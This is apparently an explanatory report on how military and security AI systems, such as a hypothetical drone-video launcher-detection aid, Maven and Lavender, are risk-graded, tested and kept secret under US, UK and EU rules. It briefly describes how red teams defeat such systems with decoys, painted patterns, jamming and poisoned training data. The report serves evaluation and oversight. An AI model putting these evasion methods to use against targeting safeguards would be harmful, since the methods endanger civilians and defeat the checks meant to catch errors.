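# Risk assessment and disclosure before AI systems are used in defence and security

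## What is assessed, by whom, and why the ordinary rules do not apply

Risk assessment of military and security AI means finding out, before a system enters service, what harm it could cause, how likely that harm is and who will be responsible for it. Disclosure means deciding who else may learn the results. Armed forces have assessed aircraft, missiles and ammunition this way for decades. AI is harder to assess because a program that learns from examples has no written rules for an inspector to read, and because it can fail in places, seasons or lighting unlike those in its training data.

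For civilian products such as medicines and lifts, public law usually sets the standard and someone outside the manufacturer checks that the product meets it. Defence ministries and intelligence services mostly write their own standards for AI, run their own tests and keep the findings secret.

Suppose an army buys a software aid that searches live drone video for mobile missile launchers. It draws a box around each one it finds, an analyst looks at the box, and an officer decides whether to order a strike. The aid does not fire weapons, but if it boxes a fuel lorry and nobody notices the mistake, it can still lead to an unintended engagement, meaning an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack.

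### Four kinds of system

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, by Goussac and Boulanin (2026) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, limits the term "military AI capability" to AI that armed forces use in planning, preparing and conducting operations. This excludes logistics, health services and personnel work, most of which raises fewer concerns under international law. Goussac and Boulanin also point out that AI is usually a component. One weapon may contain separate AI components for navigation, combining sensor data and predicting maintenance. An assessment may therefore cover a model, a software platform or a complete weapon with its crew, and a good result for one component does not guarantee a good result for the whole system.

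An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, crashed into a wall, exploded and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian officers and drone experts concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once it was close, they concluded, it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, because it had been trained to recognise them. The drones in the attack had no antennas and carried small commercial computers made by Nvidia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian news site's summary of the same investigation, adds that the group of about six drones gave off no radio signals. It also notes that the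 reporters photographed computers from two other drones, but that their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. The account of that drone therefore rests on the word of Ukrainian officials and experts.

How autonomous this drone was is debatable, because people chose the petrol station and the drone selected only the object within it. Even so, no operator could have called it off.

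A decision-support system proposes, ranks or summarises options for a person who decides. The launcher aid is one example, and the most similar real system is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how it is used. Image-recognition models label possible targets in satellite or drone video, and each appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. The user selects one, compares the aircraft or missiles within reach by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports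 that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets over the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Little separates such software from an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that a program which picks targets and assigns drones to them can itself meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon, set out in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, because the software then makes the decision to strike and the drone only carries it out. Maven, as its makers present it, does not meet that definition because a person still orders the strike, but the same code would meet it if that step were removed.

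Intelligence and border-security tools sort people and information. *Cop out security exemptions in the artificial intelligence act*, by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, reports that eu-LISA, the EU agency that manages policing and migration databases, is building tools that profile and assess travellers by algorithm. The EU's asylum agency is developing another tool to help identify applicants' nationality from the way they speak. Errors can lead to a refused entry or, at worst, a return to a country where the person is in danger. These errors are harder to see from outside than a missile strike, because even the traveller may never learn that software had a part in the decision.

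General-purpose models on classified networks are the newest kind of system. The most capable of these, called frontier models, are usually built by private companies. Anthropic's Claude was the first to run on classified US networks, after a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024, and it became the language model inside Maven. A former technology chief of the Maven programme said such models can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and suggest courses of action. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by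 September. Michael also said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok "way faster".

Those are users' impressions of speed and convenience. Neither they nor an assessment of Claude can show whether its replacements make the same mistakes. A general-purpose model also lacks a fixed operating context, meaning the places, conditions, users, opponents and tasks for which assessors examine a system. The launcher aid has one job, while a chatbot on a military network may summarise an intercepted message and rank targets on the same day.

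### Four questions

Assessors test whether the system works. For the launcher aid, they count how many of the launchers in a set of test videos it boxes, and how many of its boxes contain something else. The supplier usually runs these tests first, followed by a military test organisation. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that buyers need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims. CSIS relays a comparison from army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That comparison covers staffing and speed but does not include how often the system applied a wrong label.

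Safety engineers look for hazards, which are conditions of the system or its use that could lead to harm, and many of these lie outside the software. On the first day of the Iran war, a US cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to a preliminary military assessment that Klare cites, US intelligence maps failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials told the *New York Times* that human error was more likely the cause. A test of how well a program recognises buildings in pictures would not have caught an out-of-date map. It also would not show whether analysts who see hundreds of detections a day still look at each one. Nilza Amaral of the London institute Chatham House worries that approval could become "a mere formality" as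 people come to rely on the machine.

Military lawyers assess whether a system is lawful, in part through a legal review, in which a state checks that it can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Accuracy does not make a system lawful. If the drone in Zaporizhzhia had flown straight into a propane tank, it would have worked as its makers intended, but the attack would still have been unlawful unless the station was a military objective. A lawful weapon can also be too unreliable to be useful.

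A commander or senior official decides whether the remaining risk is worth taking, and the recorded decision to go ahead is the risk acceptance. No test or legal opinion can settle this, because it means weighing possible deaths against a military advantage and against the alternatives. Kramer reports that some experts would even require AI in future weapons, arguing that a shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit. CSIS argues that indefinite caution is "not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from each use. Opponents reply that a machine may fail to tell civilians from combatants, and that no one can fully predict what a trained system will do. Both sides need data they don't have on how often the system errs in actual use and how often people or older weapons err in the same conditions.

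Officials and critics often answer a different question from the one asked. For example, the White House stated that all 13,000 targets in Iran were legitimate military targets. That is a claim about law, not about the software's error rate or who accepted the risk of a mistake.

### What civilian law leaves out

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most detailed civilian law on the subject. For uses it ranks as high-risk, it requires suppliers to manage risks throughout a product's life, document how the system works, provide for human oversight and show adequate accuracy. None of these requirements apply to the launcher aid, because Article 2 excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion holds "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it also covers a private contractor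 that runs the aid for an army.

The Act's Recital 24 gives two reasons for the exclusion. The EU treaty leaves national security to the member states, and public international law already governs defence. The second reason is weaker for assessment than for the conduct of war. International law forbids attacks on civilians and obliges many states to review new weapons, but it does not prescribe a test method, a maximum error rate or an outside examiner, so each state has to decide these for itself.

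The Act exempts systems only where they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a video-analysis program sold to both armies and police forces is still covered for its police use. The Act covers public security, which generally includes policing and border control. The European Union's Annex III (2024), the list of high-risk uses, includes remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, and systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics. It also lists police tools that judge the reliability of evidence or the risk that a person will offend, and border tools that assess the risk a traveller poses, help decide asylum and visa applications, or identify people at the frontier, except by checking travel documents. The Act therefore covers tools like eu-LISA's traveller profiling, although police and border systems go into a part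 of the EU register that the public cannot see.

They gain little from it for now, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, postponed the duties for the uses on this list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment left the military and security exclusion unchanged. Another weakness is that one agency may screen the same traveller for a forged visa and for links to terrorism. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog, national security will probably be hard to separate from public security in practice, and a future court ruling could narrow the exclusion. Until then, a government that describes a tool as solely for national security has a strong argument that the Act does not apply.

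The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* for signature in September 2024. The treaty treats national security and defence differently. For national security, a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention", on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. A state may therefore choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services, and if it does not, critics can still hold it to that understanding. Matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty, with no such condition attached.

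The United States has reached a similar position by presidential order. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the previous administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards institute for voluntary testing, while NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, moves testing into the national security agencies and leaves accountability with their heads and commanders.

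### Who may see the evidence

Classification is the system by which a government restricts information whose release could harm national security. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which correspond to damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage. Other countries have similar systems with different levels. To read a classified document, a person needs both a clearance and a need to know. A clearance means that the government, after a background investigation, trusts the person with material up to a certain level. Need to know means that the government has separately judged that the person's work requires that document. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines is therefore not entitled to see the launcher aid's test results. Especially sensitive programmes are also divided into compartments, each with its own list of people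 allowed access. Sharing with allies requires another procedure, which CSIS calls "notoriously slow and bureaucratic".

Information about one system can be classified at several levels. The army might announce the contract for the launcher aid, mark its error rates Secret and mark the test videos Top Secret because they reveal where its drones have flown. Outside researchers can test the public version of a chatbot for as long as they like, but they cannot reach the copy on a separate, classified network, which may have different settings, data and tools.

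The central difficulty is that most of the people best placed to find a fault are not allowed to see the evidence. They are often academics who study how image recognition fails, engineers at rival firms, or aid workers who know what a village looks like from the air. But publishing the evidence can do damage. If the army reports that its image recognition system misses launchers under a certain kind of netting, the other side will use that netting to hide them.

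Secrecy can also hide the fact that there is anything to assess. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near the town of Chasiv Yar. The test reportedly took place around mid-2024, and the report surfaced in June 2026. Details of the Zaporizhzhia drone came out because its makers had left the computer unencrypted. Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images that kept it on course and, in the code, the kinds of object it had been trained to attack. Anyone guarding a petrol station who knows this can cover the tanks or move them. An independent assessor would have needed the same files to judge whether the weapon could tell a military target from a civilian one.

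## Identifying hazards and grading the risk

Before a military AI system goes to testers, safety engineers work out what could go wrong with it and how much each failure would matter. They define the operating context, list the hazards, trace each hazard's causes and consequences, grade the risk, choose measures to reduce it, and record which official accepts the remaining risk. Each step depends on the one before. For example, an engineer cannot estimate how often the launcher aid will draw a box around a civilian lorry without knowing whether it will fly over empty desert or a motorway.

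US engineers follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard usually called MIL-STD-882E, which covers defence systems from design to disposal. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), adds amendments known as Change 1 to the 2012 text. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traces them to a Pentagon plan for protecting civilians. The amendments define civilian harm and list its mitigation among the requirements a programme may have to meet, but they do not change the grading scales. Green pointed out in a 2023 talk that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. A Pentagon working group was planning a fuller revision at the time.

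### Context, hazards and causes

For the launcher aid, the operating context might be daytime summer video of open country from one model of camera, with one analyst watching each feed and an opponent who has three known types of launcher. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the main British directive on the subject, requires teams to define this context and explain it to operators and the officials responsible for the risk. The ministry warns that nobody can expect AI to work reliably outside this context or guarantee that it will make no errors within it. Teams must therefore also set limits on the system, which may concern place, time or function. The army could switch the aid off over towns or after dark, or prevent it from sending boxes to strike planners before an analyst has seen them.

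Engineers then list the hazards. The Department of Defense expects them to examine the hardware, the software, the people who use the system, and the records of accidents with similar equipment. The UK Ministry of Defence also requires them to look for hazards that the AI itself introduces, including security threats. The launcher aid, for example, may draw a box around a civilian lorry, or miss a launcher that then fires on friendly troops. Its box may lag behind a moving vehicle and settle on the car behind. The analyst may come to trust the boxes too readily, and the opponent may put out decoys.

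Each hazard has causes and consequences to trace. Suppose the aid draws a box around a lorry carrying long gas cylinders, marking it as a missile launcher. Looking for causes, the engineers may find that cylinders look like missile tubes from above, that the training videos contained few such lorries, or that the army has since fitted a different camera. To address the last two causes, the British directive advises teams to over-represent rare objects in the training data and to draw that data from the same kind of sensor that the finished system will use. The consequences could be that the analyst confirms the box, the officer sees a confirmed launcher and orders a strike, and the driver dies. A safeguard at any of these points could prevent the death.

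### The American grading matrix

MIL-STD-882E defines risk as a combination of how severe a mishap would be and how likely it is. A mishap is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment or the environment. It is Catastrophic if it could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that put three or more people in hospital, and losses from $1 million up to $10 million. Marginal covers injuries that cause someone to miss at least one working day and losses from $100,000 up to $1 million. Anything smaller is Negligible.

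Probability has five levels, from Frequent to Improbable, plus a sixth, Eliminated, for a hazard that no longer exists. Engineers cannot rate a hazard Eliminated on the basis of training or warnings, however good these are. The matrix below combines severity with probability. The numerical ranges are examples from an appendix, and a programme may define its own if it writes them down.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
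|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The grade determines who may accept the risk. Under the Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a programme manager may accept medium and low risks. A serious risk goes up to the level of the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the acquisition executive, the service's top buying official. Some of these titles may be changing, because the department, which now uses the name Department of War, gives new "portfolio acquisition executives"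 control over programmes under its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*.

The official must accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to it, and again if the hazard proves worse than expected. For serious and high risks, a user representative of equal rank must also agree. All the accepting officials work on the buying side, and nobody in the process represents the lorry driver.

### Three hazards of the launcher aid

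Suppose the engineers expect the aid to contribute to one strike on a civilian lorry in every 5,000 hours of flight. The severity is Catastrophic because the driver would probably die. The probability is 0.0002 per flight hour, which is Remote, so the risk is Serious and goes to the programme executive officer.

That grade depends on the unit of exposure. The standard lets engineers count mishaps per flight hour, per missile firing, per year or over the life of one item. If one drone flies 10,000 hours with the aid before the army retires it, the engineers should expect two such strikes over its life, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. That makes the probability Frequent and the risk High, so the decision moves up to the service's acquisition executive, although neither the software nor the estimate has changed. If 50 drones each fly 1,000 hours a year, the army should expect ten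 such strikes a year.

An analyst who trusts the boxes too readily makes the same accident more likely. Suppose a rested analyst rejects 99 of every 100 wrong boxes, and an analyst at the end of a long shift rejects only 90. Ten times as many wrong boxes then get through, and the rate rises to one strike in every 500 hours. Even measured per flight hour, the probability is now Occasional instead of Remote, and the risk is High.

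Training analysts to be more careful comes last in the standard's order of preference for mitigations. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out. If they cannot, they should change the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, then add devices that interrupt it, then add warnings, and only then turn to procedures and training. For hazards that could be Catastrophic or Critical, they should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. The army could keep the aid away from roads with civilian traffic, or block each box from the strike program until a radar image also matches a launcher. It could also add a warning that appears when the video looks unlike the training data. Shorter shifts would help too, but the army should not rely on them alone.

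Decoys are harder to grade. If the aid draws a box around an inflatable launcher and the army fires a $2 million missile at it, the loss would fall in the Critical range. But the army fired the missile on purpose, so an assessor could argue that no mishap took place. If the decoy stands in a farmyard and the strike kills a family, the severity is clearly Catastrophic.

The probability is the larger problem, because an opponent who finds a decoy that works will build more, whereas lorries do not change their appearance to fool the aid. Last month's rate may therefore be far too low. Instead of predicting the opponent's behaviour, engineers can assume that decoys will appear and grade the risk from what happens next. The risk is then High until another sensor or an analyst can reliably tell a decoy from a launcher. This assumption is cautious and may exaggerate the danger, but a low grade based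 on an opponent's past behaviour would stop being valid as soon as that behaviour changed.

### How much control the software has

Even without an opponent, the probability that software will fail is hard to estimate. The Department of Defense concedes that working out how likely a software function is to fail is "difficult at best" and cannot be done from historical data. Engineers can measure how fast a metal bracket wears out by studying other brackets, but most software is specific to its task. The standard therefore adds a second matrix, which combines severity with the degree of control the software has. The result determines how thoroughly engineers must examine the software and is not a risk grade.

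There are five categories of control:

- Autonomous software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can reliably step in before a mishap.
- Semi-autonomous software leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent a mishap.
- Redundant fault-tolerant software needs someone or something else to complete its commands, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards against each hazard.
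- Influential software informs an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap.
- Software with no safety impact does none of these things.

A supplier would probably classify the launcher aid as influential, because it only draws boxes. For a Catastrophic hazard, engineers would then have to analyse the aid's requirements and architecture and run in-depth safety tests. But the standard describes influential software as giving "safety-related" information, a term it elsewhere uses only for Marginal and Negligible harm. The redundant category fits a life-and-death decision better, and would require engineers to analyse the detailed design too. However, that category assumes several independent safeguards, and an analyst and an officer who look at the same box on the same video are hardly independent. If they do not count as independent safeguards, the aid is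 closest to semi-autonomous, and engineers must examine the code as well.

A programme manager can skip this work, but must then record the gap as a risk and have someone accept it. Skipping the most demanding set of tasks counts as a High risk.

An optional appendix to the standard grades a software defect by how many independent safeguards against a deadly mishap remain. The risk is Medium if two remain, Serious if one does and High if none do. Human actions can count as safeguards, but the analyst and the officer count as two only if each makes an independent check. If the officer approves whatever the analyst confirms, only one safeguard remains, and if the analyst also confirms whatever the aid draws a box around, none remain. The grade therefore depends on how the analyst and the officer work day to day, which an organisation chart does not show.

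Machine learning weakens this method as well. In conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement down to the lines of code that implement it. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that with machine learning this is often impossible at the detailed level. The launcher aid's behaviour depends on a very large number of values that the computer set during training. A code review can find programming errors around those values but will not explain why the aid mistakes gas cylinders for a missile. The ministry argues that testing can establish the overall level of risk even when nobody can explain an individual output. That is reasonable for lorries in familiar conditions, but much less so for decoys that the opponent has not built yet.

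When engineers have no good data, the American standard tells them to choose a probability level from a verbal description. "Remote" means "unlikely, but possible" in the life of an item. In the example scale, that level covers a thousandfold range. For the 50 drones above, it could mean anything from almost 50 wrongful strikes a year to one in twenty years. The grade in the matrix for a new learned system may therefore be little more than an expert's guess, and assessors should note this in the record.

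### Decision support in Gaza and Iran

Public evidence on how such software fails in war is thin and mostly second-hand. The most detailed account comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that rated residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that a manual check of several hundred had found about 90% correctly marked. Some described spending about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli army disputed the account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

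If the officers were right, both the error rate and the weak human check were hazards. One wrong mark in ten would count as Frequent on the American example scale, but careful analysts might still have caught most of the mistakes. A check of the target's sex could not catch them, because any man the program had mistaken for a fighter would pass. An assessor who recorded "human approval" as a safeguard would have relied on a step that could not detect the most likely error.

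In Iran the main concern is speed. With the help of Maven, US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average does not show how long anyone looked at each target, because many teams worked in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets long before. An assessor would need to know how long people spent on each target and what share of proposed targets they rejected. A rejection rate close to zero could mean that the software was excellent or that nobody was checking.

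Outdated maps, like those reported in the Minab school strike, are another hazard. If the launcher aid used an old list of military depots, an analyst might accept a doubtful box because the lorry was at a listed depot that had since become a market.

Errors in advice are also easy to overlook. In the part of its directive that covers digital systems, the UK Ministry of Defence observes that the output of these systems is usually not physical, so mistakes can be subtle, and that plausible but wrong text from a language model may mislead the reader. It advises teams to identify the operator's other sources of information so they can judge how much influence the AI will have. An analyst who can also consult radar and a recent patrol report is much better placed to notice an error than one who sees only the AI's output.

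### The British scheme and its grades

JSP 936 covers the launcher aid, since the UK Ministry of Defence gives object recognition in surveillance as an example of what is in scope. It requires an AI ethical risk assessment at the start of a project and again whenever a change to the project alters the risk. Teams must identify everyone the system could affect, including the targets of military action, and consider physical injury as well as effects on areas such as health, food supply and political freedom. The ministry separates these harms from the intended military effect and expects teams to show that the benefit of using AI outweighs the harms.

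The assessment combines impact and likelihood into one of five grades. Critical and Severe risks go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. Major risks go to a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments. The organisation running the project, such as the Army, can approve Moderate and Minor risks or delegate the decision further down. A low-cost project can therefore reach ministers even if it falls below the usual financial thresholds for doing so. AI with "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, gets special attention. For risks graded Major or above, the directive also recommends, but does not require, that the team record why it chose AI over existing technology.

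The published directive does not define the difference between a Severe risk and a Major one, and leaves the method to separate guidance. The ministry called the directive an "aiming point" because many supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the added risk.

The grade can understate the risk because the ministry bases it on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". If the main safeguard on the launcher aid is an analyst who checks each box, the assessors grade the aid as though the analyst does check. The hazard of excessive trust then barely affects the grade, and the project may need sign-off only at a junior level. The assessors could address this by grading the risk a second time, assuming that the most important safeguard fails.

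### The American framework of 2024

In the United States, National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 led to a comparable scheme, the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The Trump administration rescinded the framework in June 2026, the same month as NSPM-11. It remains a useful comparison because it sorted AI by use instead of grading hazards one by one.

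Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, to make the final decision on an asylum claim, or to remove a human from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike or to detect whether civilians were present, but only after rigorous testing and under the supervision of trained staff.

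A second group, "high-impact" uses, included AI that served as a principal basis for decisions with significant risks to safety, human rights or national security. The examples included identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military action, and labelling someone a suspected terrorist. The framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The launcher aid was not among the examples, so its status would have depended on whether the box counted as a principal basis for the strike. An army could have argued that the box was only one input among many and therefore not a principal basis.

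Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to complete a set of minimum practices. It had to state the system's purpose and expected benefit, show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and document how the system might fail and whether the data matched real conditions. The agency could not use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the unmitigated risks. It also had to test the system in a realistic setting, train operators, counter overreliance on it, and keep monitoring it in use. An independent reviewer had to evaluate the system where feasible. Officials could waive individual practices for up to a year at a time.

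For the launcher aid, the question about alternatives might have been the most useful. MIL-STD-882E helps an engineer make a chosen system safer, but it does not cover whether analysts would make fewer mistakes without the aid. The British directive comes closer because it requires teams that replace or supplement an existing method to take account of how well that method performs.

### Deliberate attacks on a scale built for accidents

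MIL-STD-882E is designed for unintended events, such as a missile exploding in its storage rack. An attack is deliberate, and commanders sometimes expect it to kill civilians. The officers who spoke to *+972* said that, early in the war, the army had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant that Lavender marked. The army denied having such a policy. Deaths that a commander foresees and authorises are not clearly "unintentional", so they may not count as a mishap. The 2012 text extends the term to environmental damage from planned events, but not to harm to people from such events. Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap in 2023, although the new definition of civilian harm covers deaths from military operations.

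The matrix is still useful for the launcher aid. The army means to hit a launcher, so the death of a lorry driver is unintentional and belongs on the scale. The matrix is harder to apply when a strike on a real launcher also kills people nearby. Lawyers and commanders weigh those deaths under the law of war, but if the aid makes strikes faster and more frequent, it may increase the number of such deaths even when it makes no mistakes. A hazard list limited to malfunctions would omit this increase.

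The severity scale also doesn't distinguish between one death and many, so the matrix puts the lorry driver's death in the same column as the deaths of more than 170 people in Minab. If the aid boxed a neighbouring state's launcher and the strike drew that state into the war, the severity would again be Catastrophic. If such an event were rated improbable, its risk would be Medium, which a programme manager may accept. The 2024 framework handled this better because it required senior approval for uses that might harm foreign policy interests or significantly affect international norms.

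The armed services can approve a different scale if they derive it from the standard one. A higher severity category for mass casualties or a wider war would at least send such risks to a more senior official. A single programme might not be free to add such a category. The Air Force (2014) told its programme offices that they could attach numbers to the probability levels but not alter the severity definitions.

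## Testing, and what test results can show

A hazard analysis often depends on probabilities that engineers have had to guess. Testing and evaluation measures whether a system meets its requirements and performs in realistic use, and it can replace some of those guesses with estimates based on test results. US documents call the wider activity test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need.

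An army would normally test the launcher aid in stages, beginning with the recognition program alone and ending with soldiers using the finished aid while other people try to defeat it. The later stages are more realistic but cost more, so the army runs fewer trials of them.

### From component tests to red teams

A component test checks one part in isolation. For the launcher aid, testers take video that the supplier did not use in training, mark every launcher by hand, run the recognition program and compare its boxes with their marks. This gives them a detection rate, the share of launchers that the program boxes, and a false-alarm rate, the share of other vehicles that it boxes. The test is cheap, and testers can repeat it overnight after every change. But the results can overstate how well the program works. If the test videos come from the same flights as the training videos, the program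 may have learned to recognise the hillside behind the launcher. The test also leaves out the camera, the radio link and the analyst, so it will not show that a slow link makes the box lag behind a moving lorry. A Pentagon checklist for responsible AI, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, therefore includes a question on whether teams have tested the sensor, the data, the model and its surroundings, first separately and then together.

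In a simulation, testers feed the aid computer-generated video. They can hide a launcher under trees, lower the sun, add snow and run thousands of variations in a day, including scenes too rare or too dangerous to stage. They learn where performance starts to fall, for example below a certain camera angle. But simulated netting may not reflect light as real netting does, and the simulation will lack any conditions the modellers did not anticipate. To find out how far they can trust the simulation, testers have to stage some of the same scenes with real vehicles and compare the results.

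Developmental tests use the complete system on a real drone. Engineers park launchers and lorries at known points on a test range, fly the drone over them and check the aid against the contract's requirements. These tests should reveal faults such as a lagging box or an overheating computer. However, the people at the screens are usually specialists who know the system well, and a test range has little of the traffic and clutter of an inhabited area.

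US law calls for operational tests under realistic combat conditions with typical military users. Ordinary analysts would work normal shifts with the launcher aid while another unit moves and hides its launchers among civilian-looking traffic. Testers would record how many launchers the analysts find, how many wrong boxes they confirm and how long they look at each one, then compare the results with those of a second group working without the aid. The main weakness is the small number of trials, because a two-week exercise may include only a few dozen encounters with a launcher. The analysts also know that nobody will die if they are wrong, and the soldiers playing the enemy may not think of the tricks a real enemy would use.

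A red team tests the system by attacking it. Its members might paint patterns on a launcher, build decoys, jam the video link or slip false examples into the training data. They then list the attacks that worked. In *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) suggests giving these lists to operators as a guide to the system's weak points. Callahan works for Scale AI, a company that supplies and evaluates AI, and so has a commercial interest in more testing. If a red team finds nothing, the army learns only that these people failed with the time and tools they had. Red teaming cannot measure a failure rate, because attackers look for the weakest point instead of sampling typical conditions.

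### How many trials are enough

Suppose the aid passes every trial. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Testers commonly ask for 95% confidence. This means running so many trials that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would pass them all at most 5% of the time. The number of trials they need is

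n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small failure rates the answer is close to 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A single failure increases the number of trials needed. If one trial fails, testers need 473 trials in all to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100.

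The trials must also be independent. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second contain 300 frames, but if they all show the same lorry from the same side, they amount to one trial. A supplier who counts each frame as a trial can therefore report a misleadingly large number after one afternoon of flying.

The engineers' hazard analysis estimated that the aid would contribute to one strike on a civilian lorry in every 5,000 flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, the army would need about 15,000 flight hours without such a strike. Fifty drones that each fly 1,000 hours a year would take almost four months to complete them. However, the army could not measure the strike rate in peacetime, because no strike follows when an analyst confirms a wrong box, and a wartime trial would put civilian lorry drivers at risk.

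Testers can instead measure how often the aid wrongly boxes a lorry as a launcher and how often analysts reject a wrong box, and then combine the two rates. They have to measure the second rate on the aid's actual errors, because a lorry that the aid mistakes for a launcher probably looks like one to a person too. Analysts who reject almost every randomly chosen lorry may still accept the ones that the aid boxes.

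The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. After 299 trials without a failure over a desert in summer, testers can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 in those conditions. But they have learned almost nothing about how the system would perform over a snow-covered town, because no one can predict from theory how a learned program will respond to a scene unlike its training data.

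Testing every combination of conditions soon takes too many trials. Four kinds of terrain, three levels of light and two types of weather make 24 combinations. At 299 trials each, the army would need 7,176 trials without a failure. Testers can run fewer if they assume that, say, rain has the same effect in every kind of terrain, but the result then depends on that assumption. Because a result holds only for the conditions it covers, the old trials no longer prove how well the aid works once the army fits a different camera, the supplier retrains the program or the opponent repaints the launchers, although it may still work just as well.

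### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Even if the aid performs equally well everywhere, its flags can be reliable in one place and mostly wrong in another. Suppose it detects 90% of launchers and falsely flags 1% of other vehicles, and it flies over an area with 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are launchers. It flags 90 launchers and 99 other vehicles, so only 48% of its 189 flags are right.

In an area where 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, the same aid raises 900 true flags and 90 false ones, so 91% of its flags are right. It makes each kind of error at the same rate in both areas. The difference in how often its flags are right comes entirely from the share of vehicles that are launchers, which statisticians call the base rate.

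| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Share of all vehicles judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% | 98.1% |

The last column shows what people usually mean by accuracy, and it rises as the flags become less reliable. The aid scores highest where more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong, because nearly all the vehicles there are ordinary lorries and it correctly ignores most of them. A program that never flagged anything would score even higher there, at 99.9%.

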